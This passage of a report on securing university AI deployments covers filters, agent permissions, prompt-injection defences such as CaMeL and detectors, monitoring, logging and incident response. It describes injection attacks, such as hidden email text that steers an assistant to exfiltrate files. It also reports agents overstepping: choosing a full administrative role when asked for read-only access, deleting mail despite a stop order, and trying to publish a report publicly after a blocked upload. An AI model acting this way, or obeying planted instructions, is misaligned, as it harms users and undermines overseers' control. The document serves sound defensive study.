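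These studies count refusals but don't track what happens afterward, so it is unclear how much over-blocking harms research. A researcher might spend two minutes rephrasing a question, or might give up on the approved tool and use a personal account. Amer and colleagues argue that refusals can also make people less safe, for example if a security tool withholds an unfamiliar idea that would have revealed a weakness. They present this as a possibility, without measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that every refusal is harmless.

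Strict filters are easiest to justify where one successful misuse could be catastrophic. At a false positive rate of 1%, blocking is worthwhile on the imaginary campus if stopping one misuse is worth more than 111 wrongful refusals. Blocking clearly passes this test for instructions to make a nerve agent and clearly fails it for a rude message to a flatmate. A fake login page falls in between, depending on whether the student could get one elsewhere. Strictness is also easier to justify because attackers will keep trying whatever the filter lets through, while an honest user can explain what they need.

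Loosening a filter carelessly can make it miss many more harmful answers. HaloGuard's developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and retrained the model. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the model had begun to treat whole topics as safe. Training it on a safe and a harmful answer to the same question worked better. On the six English tests, false positives fell by 38%, and the model also missed fewer harmful answers.

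A university can be strict about a few severe harms and more lenient about the rest. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refuse about 0.05% of traffic, which shows that a narrow filter can be strict without blocking many requests. For lesser harms, logging the request or warning the user may be enough. Researchers whose approved work falls within a strictly filtered category could use verified accounts. To find out who needs them, the university can compare refusal rates by department and read a sample of the refusals where the rate is high.

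## Limits on agents and protection against prompt injection

A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can send a letter, delete a folder or pay an invoice before anyone reads its output. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, and may never sign in to the system. An agent that follows those instructions still works under an employee's account, so access controls don't block it, and an input filter detects no problem in the employee's own request.

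### An email assistant and a hidden instruction

Suppose an administrator in a university's appeals office asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can read her inbox, search older messages and send mail in her name. One message from outside looks like a polite enquiry but contains hidden text telling the assistant to find recent appeal files and send them to an outside address. The model receives the administrator's request, the enquiry and the hidden text as one stream of words, and it may follow the hidden instructions.

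The university can't guarantee that the model will ignore the hidden text. It does control the permissions that the theft depends on.

| Permission removed | Effect on the theft | What the administrator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new mail | Stops it | The summary she asked for |
| Searching older mail | Limits it to the morning's messages | Answers that draw on past correspondence |
| Sending mail outside the university | Stops it, if the assistant has no other way out | Automatic replies to outsiders |
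| Deleting mail | None | Automatic tidying |

Removing the assistant's permission to send mail outside the university breaks the chain with the least disruption, since the assistant can still draft a reply for the administrator to send. The condition in the table still matters, because a calendar invitation, a shared link or a web request can also carry text out of the university. The hidden text could also still make the assistant leave a complaint out of the summary or misstate a deadline.

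### Credentials, tools and read-only defaults

Caltech applies the same reasoning to all its agents. They may call only approved tools, each with a stated scope, and must use credentials with only the permissions the task requires.

An agent with its own credentials can have fewer rights than the employee it works for, and the logs record which of the two acted. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the IT department can cancel its credentials without locking the employee out. But someone has to create, renew and cancel credentials for every agent, and an agent with fewer rights will fail at some tasks the employee could do.

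Narrow credentials also protect against an agent that exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the command, and a credential that could not grant such roles would also have stopped it.

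Instructing an agent is a poor substitute for restricting its permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

A short list of approved tools keeps an agent that answers questions about timetables from reaching the payroll system. Staff have to wait longer, because each new task may need a request to the people who maintain the list. The list also does not prevent misuse of a tool that the task requires. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested this at Amazon with 90 tasks in which an outsider supplies text meant to corrupt the user's own task. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item when the platform's records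 authorise a refund of $899.99 but the buyer's evidence gives a higher figure. Progent, a system in which a language model writes rules about the tools and arguments an agent may use, lowered the average success rate of such attacks only from 17.0% to 15.4%. The share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 95.3% to 74.9%.

An agent with read-only access by default can look things up but needs further permission to change anything. This prevents deletions and false payments, but it is most inconvenient where automation would save the most work. For example, if an assistant can read forty interviewers' calendars but can't book a meeting, a person still has to do the tedious work of booking.

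### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

Many agents write and run code, which could do anything the computer allows. A sandbox is a closed environment where code can reach only the files and network addresses an administrator has permitted. Caltech bans arbitrary code in production unless it runs in a sandbox. InfoQ (2026) reports that on claude.ai, Anthropic runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files.

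According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Otherwise an agent could use the network to send out any secret it can read, or use its file access to change the settings that confine it. Secrets are safest outside the sandbox. Willison quotes Anthropic's observation that credentials which never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether through an attacker, a user or a model that finds an unexpected workaround.

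Sandboxes can also save work. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut requests for permission by 84%, because code that can't reach anything important doesn't need a person's approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since somebody must configure each new capability.

Limits on outgoing connections cause little trouble for an agent that works on internal records, but they seriously handicap one that searches the literature, because nobody can list in advance every site it may need. A university could instead run two agents, one that reads the open web and holds no confidential data, and one that handles confidential data and can't reach the web. The private connections that Caltech requires cover only the path between the university and the model, so they would not stop an email tool from sending a message outside. To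 prevent that, Caltech relies on limits to each tool's scope and on filters for downloads and external calls.

Attackers can exploit destinations that an agent is allowed to contact. In a May 2026 post on how it contains its agents, Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures have involved approved destinations. wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* summarises one case, in which a malicious file in a user's workspace led Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list, and the check on outgoing connections allowed it because the rule covered the address but not the account. Anthropic fixed the fault by adding a check inside the virtual machine that accepts only the credentials issued to that session.

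### When a monitor can be exact

A rule about actions can be much easier to enforce than a rule about text, and Amer and colleagues prove when a rule about actions can be enforced perfectly. Their second theorem concerns a monitor, a program that watches an agent's actions one by one and can stop the agent before the next. A policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and a forbidden sequence stays forbidden whatever actions follow. An exact monitor stops the agent just before its sequence of actions becomes forbidden, and never at any other time.

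By Theorem 2, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions is forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, the monitor can run it before each action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence is forbidden by feeding it to the monitor one action at a time and seeing whether the monitor stops it.

The most useful case is a policy that simply names a set H of harmful actions. The monitor stops the agent before action a exactly when

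a ∈ H.

Checking whether an action is on a list of forbidden ones is trivial. The administrator's university could put "send mail to an outside address" on the list and place the monitor between the assistant and the mail server. The monitor would then block these messages even if the model followed the hidden text, whatever language or code it was written in. A filter that reads programs in advance can't offer the same guarantee, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will perform a harmful action. It is therefore better to control an agent when it acts than to judge the text that prompted the action.

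The guarantee holds only if the institution can name the harmful actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop any of them. It fails, for example, if the agent also has a web browser that the monitor doesn't cover. One response is to put the monitor in the operating system, which every program on the machine has to go through. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests such a monitor on an agent based on GPT-5.1. In its developers' tests, the monitor's success rate in stopping attacks was more than 15 times that of defences that only add warnings to the prompt, and the agent completed a comparable share of its tasks.

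Theorem 2 does not help when a permitted action delivers harmful content. If the policy forbids sending a misleading letter, the monitor has to judge the letter, which brings back all the difficulties of filters. An action can also be harmful because of what came before it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the individual invoices into the report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the message contains the invoices the user said not to send.

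The theorem does allow rules that depend on earlier actions, such as "after opening a disciplinary file, send nothing outside", provided the monitor has the whole history. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor like this. When an agent creates a file, the monitor records every source that went into it, so the record for the report includes the invoices. It then compares the proposed action with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In their test, the software blocked both violations and unknowns.

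| | Harmful runs in which the agent did damage | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no monitor | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with monitor | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B, no monitor | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B, with monitor | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

These are good results with only minor drawbacks, but the agents used small models and the 120 harmful runs came from only 24 scenarios. The monitor also depended on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of them, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and agents completed 77% of the harmless tasks. A university whose agents use tools from several suppliers may well have similar gaps in its records.

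### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A more ambitious approach is to build the agent so that outside text cannot influence what it does. The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. For example, the administrator might ask the assistant to send a colleague the room number from this morning's message from the estates office.

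1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but not her mail. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the room number and sends it to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs to understand the message, it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as "Room 214".
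4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

Hidden text in the message could make the quarantined model return the wrong room. It could not add a step that forwards the appeal files, because the planning model had finished the program before the message was opened. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor, explains that separating the two models protects only the plan. Without the labels in step 4, an attacker could still corrupt the data that flows through the plan. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

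In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate to each other. One agent may include text from an email in its instructions to a second agent, which then treats the text as a trusted request. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks attempts to mix them. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL.

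Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the estates office's message says that the room has changed and the new number is in an attachment, an ordinary agent opens the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for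 that possibility.

Zhang and colleagues report a far higher price. They compared seven defences, averaging over five models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text as data (Spotlighting) | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result (Sandwich) | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing injections (DRIFT, isolation only) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
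| The same, plus checks against a plan (DRIFT, full) | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Rules on tools and arguments (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Checking that evidence supports each action (ARGUS) | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

An assistant that completes only 13% of its tasks is useless, even if it is safe. The two studies tested CaMeL under different rules. Zhang and colleagues required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields. This stops a false refund but probably also blocked much of the legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched such data rules off, so their figures don't reflect the legitimate work the rules might block or the attacks that only the rules would stop. Peters-Gill's co-author Ilia Shumailov also helped create CaMeL.

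Other evidence is mixed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% on newly written test cases, but that agents completed only 27.5% of their tasks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a simplified version of CaMeL produced no clear reduction in attacks. The researchers limit this finding to their adaptation, which kept CaMeL's data policy but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. An institution offered a product "based on CaMeL" should therefore ask which parts the product includes and test them.

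For now, the design suits narrow, predictable jobs, such as copying dates from incoming forms into a calendar. It works much less well for a general office assistant, though the gap is narrowing as models get better at planning.

### How well injection detectors hold up

Detectors scan what an agent reads for planted text, without changing the agent itself. They are much easier to install than CaMeL and only slightly reduce the work agents complete. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the DRIFT detector cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, and agents still completed 98% of harmless tasks.

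That average combines very different results for different kinds of attack. In tests with two models, DRIFT completely removed 78% to 85% of the planted texts that openly gave the agent a new goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. A false fact can't be recognized from its wording because it reads like ordinary business correspondence. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the source has the authority to settle the question. A supplier has the authority to state its own telephone number, for example, but not how much the university has agreed to pay. An institution can build this check into an agent's tools by having them take amounts and bank details only from the institution's own records.

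Results also vary widely between detectors. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, PromptArmor and a detector based on the DeBERTa language model each reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 7.5%, but agents completed 90% of their tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the DeBERTa detector. With a third defence, MELON, 20% of attacks succeeded, which is no better than with no defence. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so small differences between them mean little. On the older cases selected for comparison, no attack succeeded with or without a defence, because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them all. A supplier that tests only on old cases can therefore report a perfect score for a detector that contributes nothing.

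The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in "auto mode", in which probes scan what the agent reads and a classifier checks its actions before it takes them. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a comparable automatic review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models even without auto mode, so the test is far stronger evidence for the models' own resistance than for the detector. With 72 distinct scenarios, the zero result is also consistent with about 4% of similar scenarios succeeding.

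Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested the classifier on its own with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use. An administrator who receives thousands of outside messages a year has reason to keep the limit on outgoing mail even if the miss rate is far below 7%, because the limit still works when the classifier misses an attack.

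### Human approval and approval fatigue

Some actions are useful enough to allow but too dangerous for an agent to take alone, such as paying a new supplier or writing to a student about an appeal. The usual safeguard is to hold these actions until a person approves them. Caltech's standards don't require this for agents, but they do require two people to approve new releases of services on SageMaker.

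One objection to requiring human approval is that people stop reading what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to the company's August 2026 figures. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading them. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, without warning, replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

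Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells the product and gains when agents run longer without interruption. The testers also had nothing to lose, so an employee guarding her department's files might catch more than the testers' 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to explain away and is what one would expect from fatigue.

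*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files in ordinary use. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that after a refusal, agents often look for another way to reach the same goal. One of Anthropic's agents did this after it failed to upload a report to an internal drive. It tried to publish the report on a public site instead, but a classifier blocked the attempt.

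In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unauthorized actions than people who approved each action individually. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant that attempted seven actions beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, while those who first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked about 40%. The second group had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to decide as the actions came up, and they mostly said yes. Not every approval was a mistake, since nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Still, an institution should not rely on staff to set their own protective rules, and should set "never" rules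 centrally for actions that nobody's job requires.

Better information helps more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject proposed actions, half of them harmful. With a short description of the action, as in most current products, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful ones. With the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When the screen also stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from the individual invoices, they still approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance, but the improvement over the short description is large. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions.

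People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejected plans were presumably turned down for their quality and not their safety, but the rejections show that users read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving whole plans as one way to reduce fatigue. A plan can't show what an agent will find in a document it hasn't opened yet, so the final payment or message still needs its own check.

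Approval fatigue is therefore a strong objection to requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one to requiring it for a few actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Amer and colleagues add that an approval step counts as oversight only if the person has enough information, time and authority to refuse. If the administrator approves five outside messages a day at 33 seconds each, she spends less than three minutes and can read every one. Fifty would take her nearly half an hour, and she would probably stop reading long before the end.

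## Logging, abuse detection and incident response

Some misuse will get past every safeguard described so far. Logs let an institution find that misuse afterwards and work out how much harm it caused. But the most informative logs contain private conversations, so a university has to decide how much to record and who may read it.

### What a log can record

Amazon's log for Bedrock is fairly typical of what a cloud provider can offer. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each entry can include the time, the caller's identity, the model, the full text of the request and the answer, and the number of tokens in each. An institution can add the results of its own filters.

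| Record | What an investigator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Account or API key | Whose credentials made the request | Who was using them |
| Time | The order of events, and whether odd use began after a theft | Whether a request at 3 a.m. means misuse or a deadline |
| Model | Whether somebody used an expensive or unapproved model | What they wanted it for |
| Token counts | The cost, and whether long texts went in or came out | What those texts contained |
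| Filter verdicts | Whether one account keeps breaking the same rule | Whether the filter was right |
| Full text | What the user asked, disclosed and received | The user's purpose |

AWS leaves this logging off by default, and it covers only calls through one of Bedrock's endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. If a campus chatbot makes all its calls under a single role, the identity field in every entry will show the chatbot rather than the person using it. To identify users, the chatbot has to attach a code for each one in an optional field or keep its own log that links requests to people.

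Caltech also requires AWS CloudTrail to record API calls and AWS CloudWatch to measure use, and collects their output in a central system that alerts its security staff. It tags each resource with its owner and class of data, so an investigator can quickly see whose project is involved and how sensitive its data is.

### Patterns across many messages

Caltech's standards list four things to monitor: unusual token use, sudden rises in model calls, forbidden categories of content, and attempts to gain access across accounts. The standards set no thresholds, so the security staff have to decide what counts as unusual.

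The first two items catch different behaviour. Someone copying a document collection may send a few requests with very long answers, while someone reselling access through a stolen key may send a great many requests with short ones. A sudden surge in requests is easy to notice. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes an earlier case in which a thief ran up $82,314 on an account that usually cost about $180 a month.

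The early signs of a stolen key are much harder to spot than the heavy use that follows. O RLY CYBER (2026), a social media account that summarises security research, relays a description by Datadog Security Labs of how thieves test stolen AWS keys. A program checks that the key works, lists the models available in several regions, and sends a tiny prompt, often with a limit of four tokens. These steps hardly change total use, but a laboratory's analysis script has little reason to list models in several regions. An alert on that sequence might therefore let the university cancel the key before the expensive use begins.

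Counting use by account can miss a thief who keeps changing accounts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes a November 2026 report in which Google describes an attacker who continually created and deleted short-lived accounts to get around rate limits. Monitoring total use across the whole project would still reveal a surge in use.

Caltech's rule on access across accounts appears to concern AWS accounts, not people's logins. It would detect an attempt to reach the admissions office's assistant from a research experiment. If a student's account signs in from two continents within an hour, the evidence is in the single sign-on records, so somebody has to check those too.

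Repeated refusals are more informative than a single one. Suppose the imaginary campus's weekly prompts come from about 16,700 users who send 30 each. If the 5,000 or so false alarms from a filter with a 1% false positive rate fell at random across users, only about 55 harmless users would collect three or more, few enough for a reviewer to check. In practice the errors cluster on certain users, and a toxicologist whose prompts are wrongly flagged 10% of the time has a 59% chance of reaching three in a given week. Counting refusals also misses anyone who needs only one forbidden answer.

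The hardest pattern to detect is a series of individually harmless requests. Over two weeks, a student might ask for a summary of how the IT department words its notices, the code for a login form, and advice on registering a web address. Each request has an ordinary use, but together they could produce a fake login page. A filter that checks whole conversations would miss the pattern if the student made each request in a new conversation. To detect it, software has to link a person's requests over days or weeks, which requires keeping records that many universities promise not to examine.

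### Arguments for and against keeping conversations

Only the full text of a conversation shows what somebody asked for. If a payroll clerk pastes a spreadsheet into the wrong chatbot, the university needs to know whether it contained five names or five thousand. Reading the prompts can also clear someone, such as a toxicologist whose work sets off three alarms in a week. Public universities may also have legal reasons to keep some of the text. The University of Washington, for example, treats employees' prompts as university records, like the text of emails.

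One argument against reading students' conversations is that students ask chatbots about illness, debt, immigration and complaints against lecturers, and some will stop asking if they think the university is reading. Reading researchers' conversations also threatens academic freedom. A prompt may contain an unpublished idea, or a question about a subject that a donor or head of department would prefer to avoid, and researchers will pursue these less freely if an administrator can read them.

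Illingworth wrote in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (September 2026) that no employer had been shown to have disciplined an employee over the contents of an enterprise AI tool. This is somewhat reassuring, though employees may never learn what a manager has read.

People outside the university can also obtain stored text. In May 2026 a criminal group stole roughly 275 million records from about 8,800 institutions by hacking Instructure, which makes the course-management system Canvas, according to The Daily Nexus' *What Canvas knows about you* (2026). A large store of students' chatbot conversations would be at least as attractive a target. Lawyers can also demand records in a lawsuit. The University of Nebraska's advice on this is to treat every interaction with an AI tool "as if it could be made public".

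### What universities promise

The published terms of American universities differ widely, as the next table shows for five of them. The entries come from the University of Colorado Boulder's notice *ChatGPT Edu*; a statement by SDSU, the San Diego campus of CSU; UMass Amherst's privacy statement for a chat platform it built itself; Harvard's *AI Sandbox Privacy Statement*; and the University of Michigan's *ITS AI Services Privacy Notice* (2025) and *AI Data* page.

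| University | What it can see or keeps | Period stated | Who may read individual conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU Boulder | Activity figures for named users | 90 days | IT staff can't; officials may request data through legal processes |
| SDSU | Basic account details and totals without names | None | Designated security staff, after lawyers approve a legal order or a response to a critical threat |
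| UMass Amherst | Full conversations | Until the user deletes them | A few developers, if university policy requires it |
| Harvard | Full conversations | None | Staff who meet the conditions of its policy on electronic information |
| University of Michigan | Prompts, uploaded files, device details and role | None | People with authorisation and a business need |

Metadata, the records about a conversation other than its text, reveals less than the conversation but is not anonymous. Through ChatGPT Edu, CU Boulder can see a person's name, department, number of messages and rank among users by volume. SDSU offers the same product but limits itself to totals, and argues that monitoring individuals would be contrary to the privacy design of its AI tools. Since CU Boulder gets figures for named users, SDSU's limit must rest at least partly on its own policy, which is easier to break than a limit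 built into the software. SDSU also offers Copilot. Illingworth adds that Microsoft's compliance software audits every Copilot interaction and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them.

SDSU also gives up much of its ability to detect misuse because its staff see only usage totals. They could tell that use had doubled but not which account was responsible, so they would depend on the vendor to find most misuse.

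Several universities have promised to use their records for purposes that don't obviously include looking for misuse. CU Boulder collects its figures to study adoption and fix service problems. Michigan lists quotas, billing and technical support, although it also refers to a separate policy on monitoring. The University of Auckland's *AI assistants at the University* describes an identifiable record of every logged-in conversation, which the university will use only to check how well the assistants work. A university that intends to search conversations for misuse should say so in its notice before it starts.

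Short retention periods limit what a thief or a lawyer can obtain, but they can also destroy evidence of misuse. Boston College's version of Gemini saves activity for up to 72 hours, so the text of a Monday conversation may be gone by Thursday. UMass Amherst users, including any who misuse the system, can delete their chats at any time. The university says its temporary chats have "no storage" but deletes them after 30 days, so some copy must exist until then. For ChatGPT Edu, UCCS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives a 30-day limit for removing deleted chats from OpenAI's systems, except where legal or security obligations apply. Caltech keeps prompt logs only as long as audits and troubleshooting require, but doesn't give a number of days. It reviews its keys monthly, so a theft found in a review could be a month old. Keeping text for a little over a month and metadata for three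 months would cover that case.

Automated summaries without names are another compromise. Software could sort a week's prompts by topic and report only how many fell under each, leaving out topics with so few users that a reader could guess who they were. A sudden rise in requests for login pages would appear in the summary, and the university could warn everyone about phishing. But the summary would not identify who made the requests, and the software would still have to process every conversation.

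Harvard has the most developed rules for reading individual accounts. *Electronic communications policy draft released by Harvard for comment* (Harvard Magazine, 2014) describes the task force proposals that led to them. The task force proposed allowing access only for an important university purpose, usually with approval from the head of the school concerned, and with a strong presumption that the user would be notified. Under Harvard's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which took effect in 2023, software may scan accounts for malware or exposed identity numbers, but a person who wants to search them for hate speech or other questionable content should get authorisation. Staff may investigate a hacked account without authorisation, though they should notify a user whose activity they are specifically investigating. If somebody's safety is at risk and there is no time to get authorisation, they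 may act first and report afterwards. The rules also cover accounts that a vendor supplies under contract, so they would apply to a licensed chat product.

A committee led by faculty checks how staff use these powers. Harvard's *Electronic Communications Policy Oversight Committee* records 39 searches in the 2018 financial year, 31 of them for legal matters and three for internal misconduct investigations. In 2023 there were 124 requests, and the number of legal cases was growing every year. After an emailed bomb scare, the committee reviewed how staff had traced the sender and found that the rules had not caused undue delay. These figures cover email and files as well, so they don't show how well the rules suit chatbots. Still, Harvard has run the system for over a decade at a manageable volume. It is the best of these compromises for a university that stores conversations, because it keeps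 the evidence available and requires someone to give a reason for reading it.

### Responding to a stolen key

Suppose the doctoral student from the earlier example publishes the code containing the laboratory's API key late one evening.

A university has to detect an attack before it can respond, and attacks can be fast. The owner of a Polish taxi-dispatch service described one in *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). On 10 July 2026, between 01:05 and 02:35 UTC, somebody sent 1,041,183 requests to Google's models through the company's account, at about $155 a minute. The account had almost no traffic before or after. An alert that waited for office hours would have come too late, which is why Caltech requires round-the-clock escalation to its security staff. People who notice something odd also need somewhere to report it, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs lacked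 such a channel for its AI tools.

The person on call then disables the key, but this may not be enough, because thieves often use one credential to create others. TechRadar quotes Google's account of a group that tried to generate more keys and switch on further services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Staff therefore have to find and close every key, account and service that has appeared since the theft. They should not rely on a spending limit to contain the cost. The customer in the Tom's Hardware article had a $7 budget and a $1,400 cap and still received a bill for about $18,000. Another user reported a $44,000 bill that rose to $128,000 after they paused the API, although some of the increase may have been earlier charges arriving late.

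Before cleanup begins, staff should copy the logs to storage that the stolen credentials can't reach and suspend automatic deletion. They must also check whether the thief tampered with the logging itself. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* recommends restoring logging to its approved destination, treating anything sent elsewhere as exposed, and letting only a few administrators change these settings.

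The stolen key's permissions determine what the thief could have read. A key that only sends prompts to a model risks little more than the laboratory's budget. If it also opens saved conversations, document collections or tools, the damage may be far greater. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* warns that hijacked access can expose customer information and source code, and lead attackers to file systems and databases connected to the model. Investigators should compare what the key allowed with what the logs show, and assume that data was exposed where the logs have gaps.

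The university should notify the laboratory and the cloud provider at once, its privacy office if personal data may have leaked, and the people affected where the law requires it. It should not expect a refund. The Polish company reports in *Final denial on the $13,946 unauthorized Gemini charges* that Google refused its refund request three times, giving a different reason each time. Google first said there was no evidence of abuse, although by the company's account Google's trust and safety staff had flagged the project. This is only the customer's side of the dispute, but the logs were not enough to get the charges refunded.

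The student removes the key from the code and its published history, and the university issues a new one with fewer permissions and a firm quota. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the victim also changed other credentials, turned on two-factor login and tightened permissions, but only after the theft. Older keys also need attention, because some that Google Cloud customers used to treat as mere project identifiers become working Gemini credentials once somebody activates the Gemini API in the same project. A university could have such keys on public web pages that nobody has looked at in years.

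Finally, the staff should test the repair by checking that the old key no longer works. They should also send a harmless burst of requests with a test key, check that the alert reaches the person on call, and time how long that person takes to cut off access.

### Who can switch the system off

Switching off a campus-wide assistant affects far more people than disabling one laboratory's API key, and a junior member of staff may hesitate to do it in the middle of the night. Caltech makes its chief information officer, chief information security officer and security team responsible and accountable for incident response, but its standards don't specify which of them may shut down a whole assistant, under what conditions or how quickly.

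Many organisations seem just as unprepared. For its AI Pulse Poll, ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. 56% did not know, 32% thought it could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% expected it to take longer. In the European results, which ISACA released separately, 59% did not know and 21% thought it could do so within half an hour.

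Respondents who did not know how quickly their organisation could stop an AI system may still work for one that could do so, since the poll included auditors and privacy specialists who would never switch anything off themselves. ISACA also sells training in this field, so it has an interest in alarming results. More tellingly, only 12% said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*. If so few organisations test the process, even the respondents who expected to stop a system within the hour were mostly estimating. At the rate the Polish company paid, taking an hour to stop a system would cost about $9,300.

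A sensible rule would let the security officer on call disable any key, agent or assistant without asking permission, and require the service's owner and the security team to agree before it is turned back on. A mistaken shutdown usually causes a few hours of inconvenience. Where it could do more harm, as with a tool that hospital staff use during treatment, the institution needs a manual procedure ready before the tool goes into service.

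Respondents to the same poll also did not agree on who would ultimately answer for serious harm from an AI system. Of those polled, 28% named their board or executives, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, and 20% did not know.

### Consequences for users, and appeals

Universities mostly apply their existing IT rules to people who misuse a model. CU Boulder's *Acceptable Use* lets the university suspend or revoke access when users break policy or abuse IT resources. Caltech refers persistent violations to its senior technology officers, its lawyers and the relevant governance bodies.

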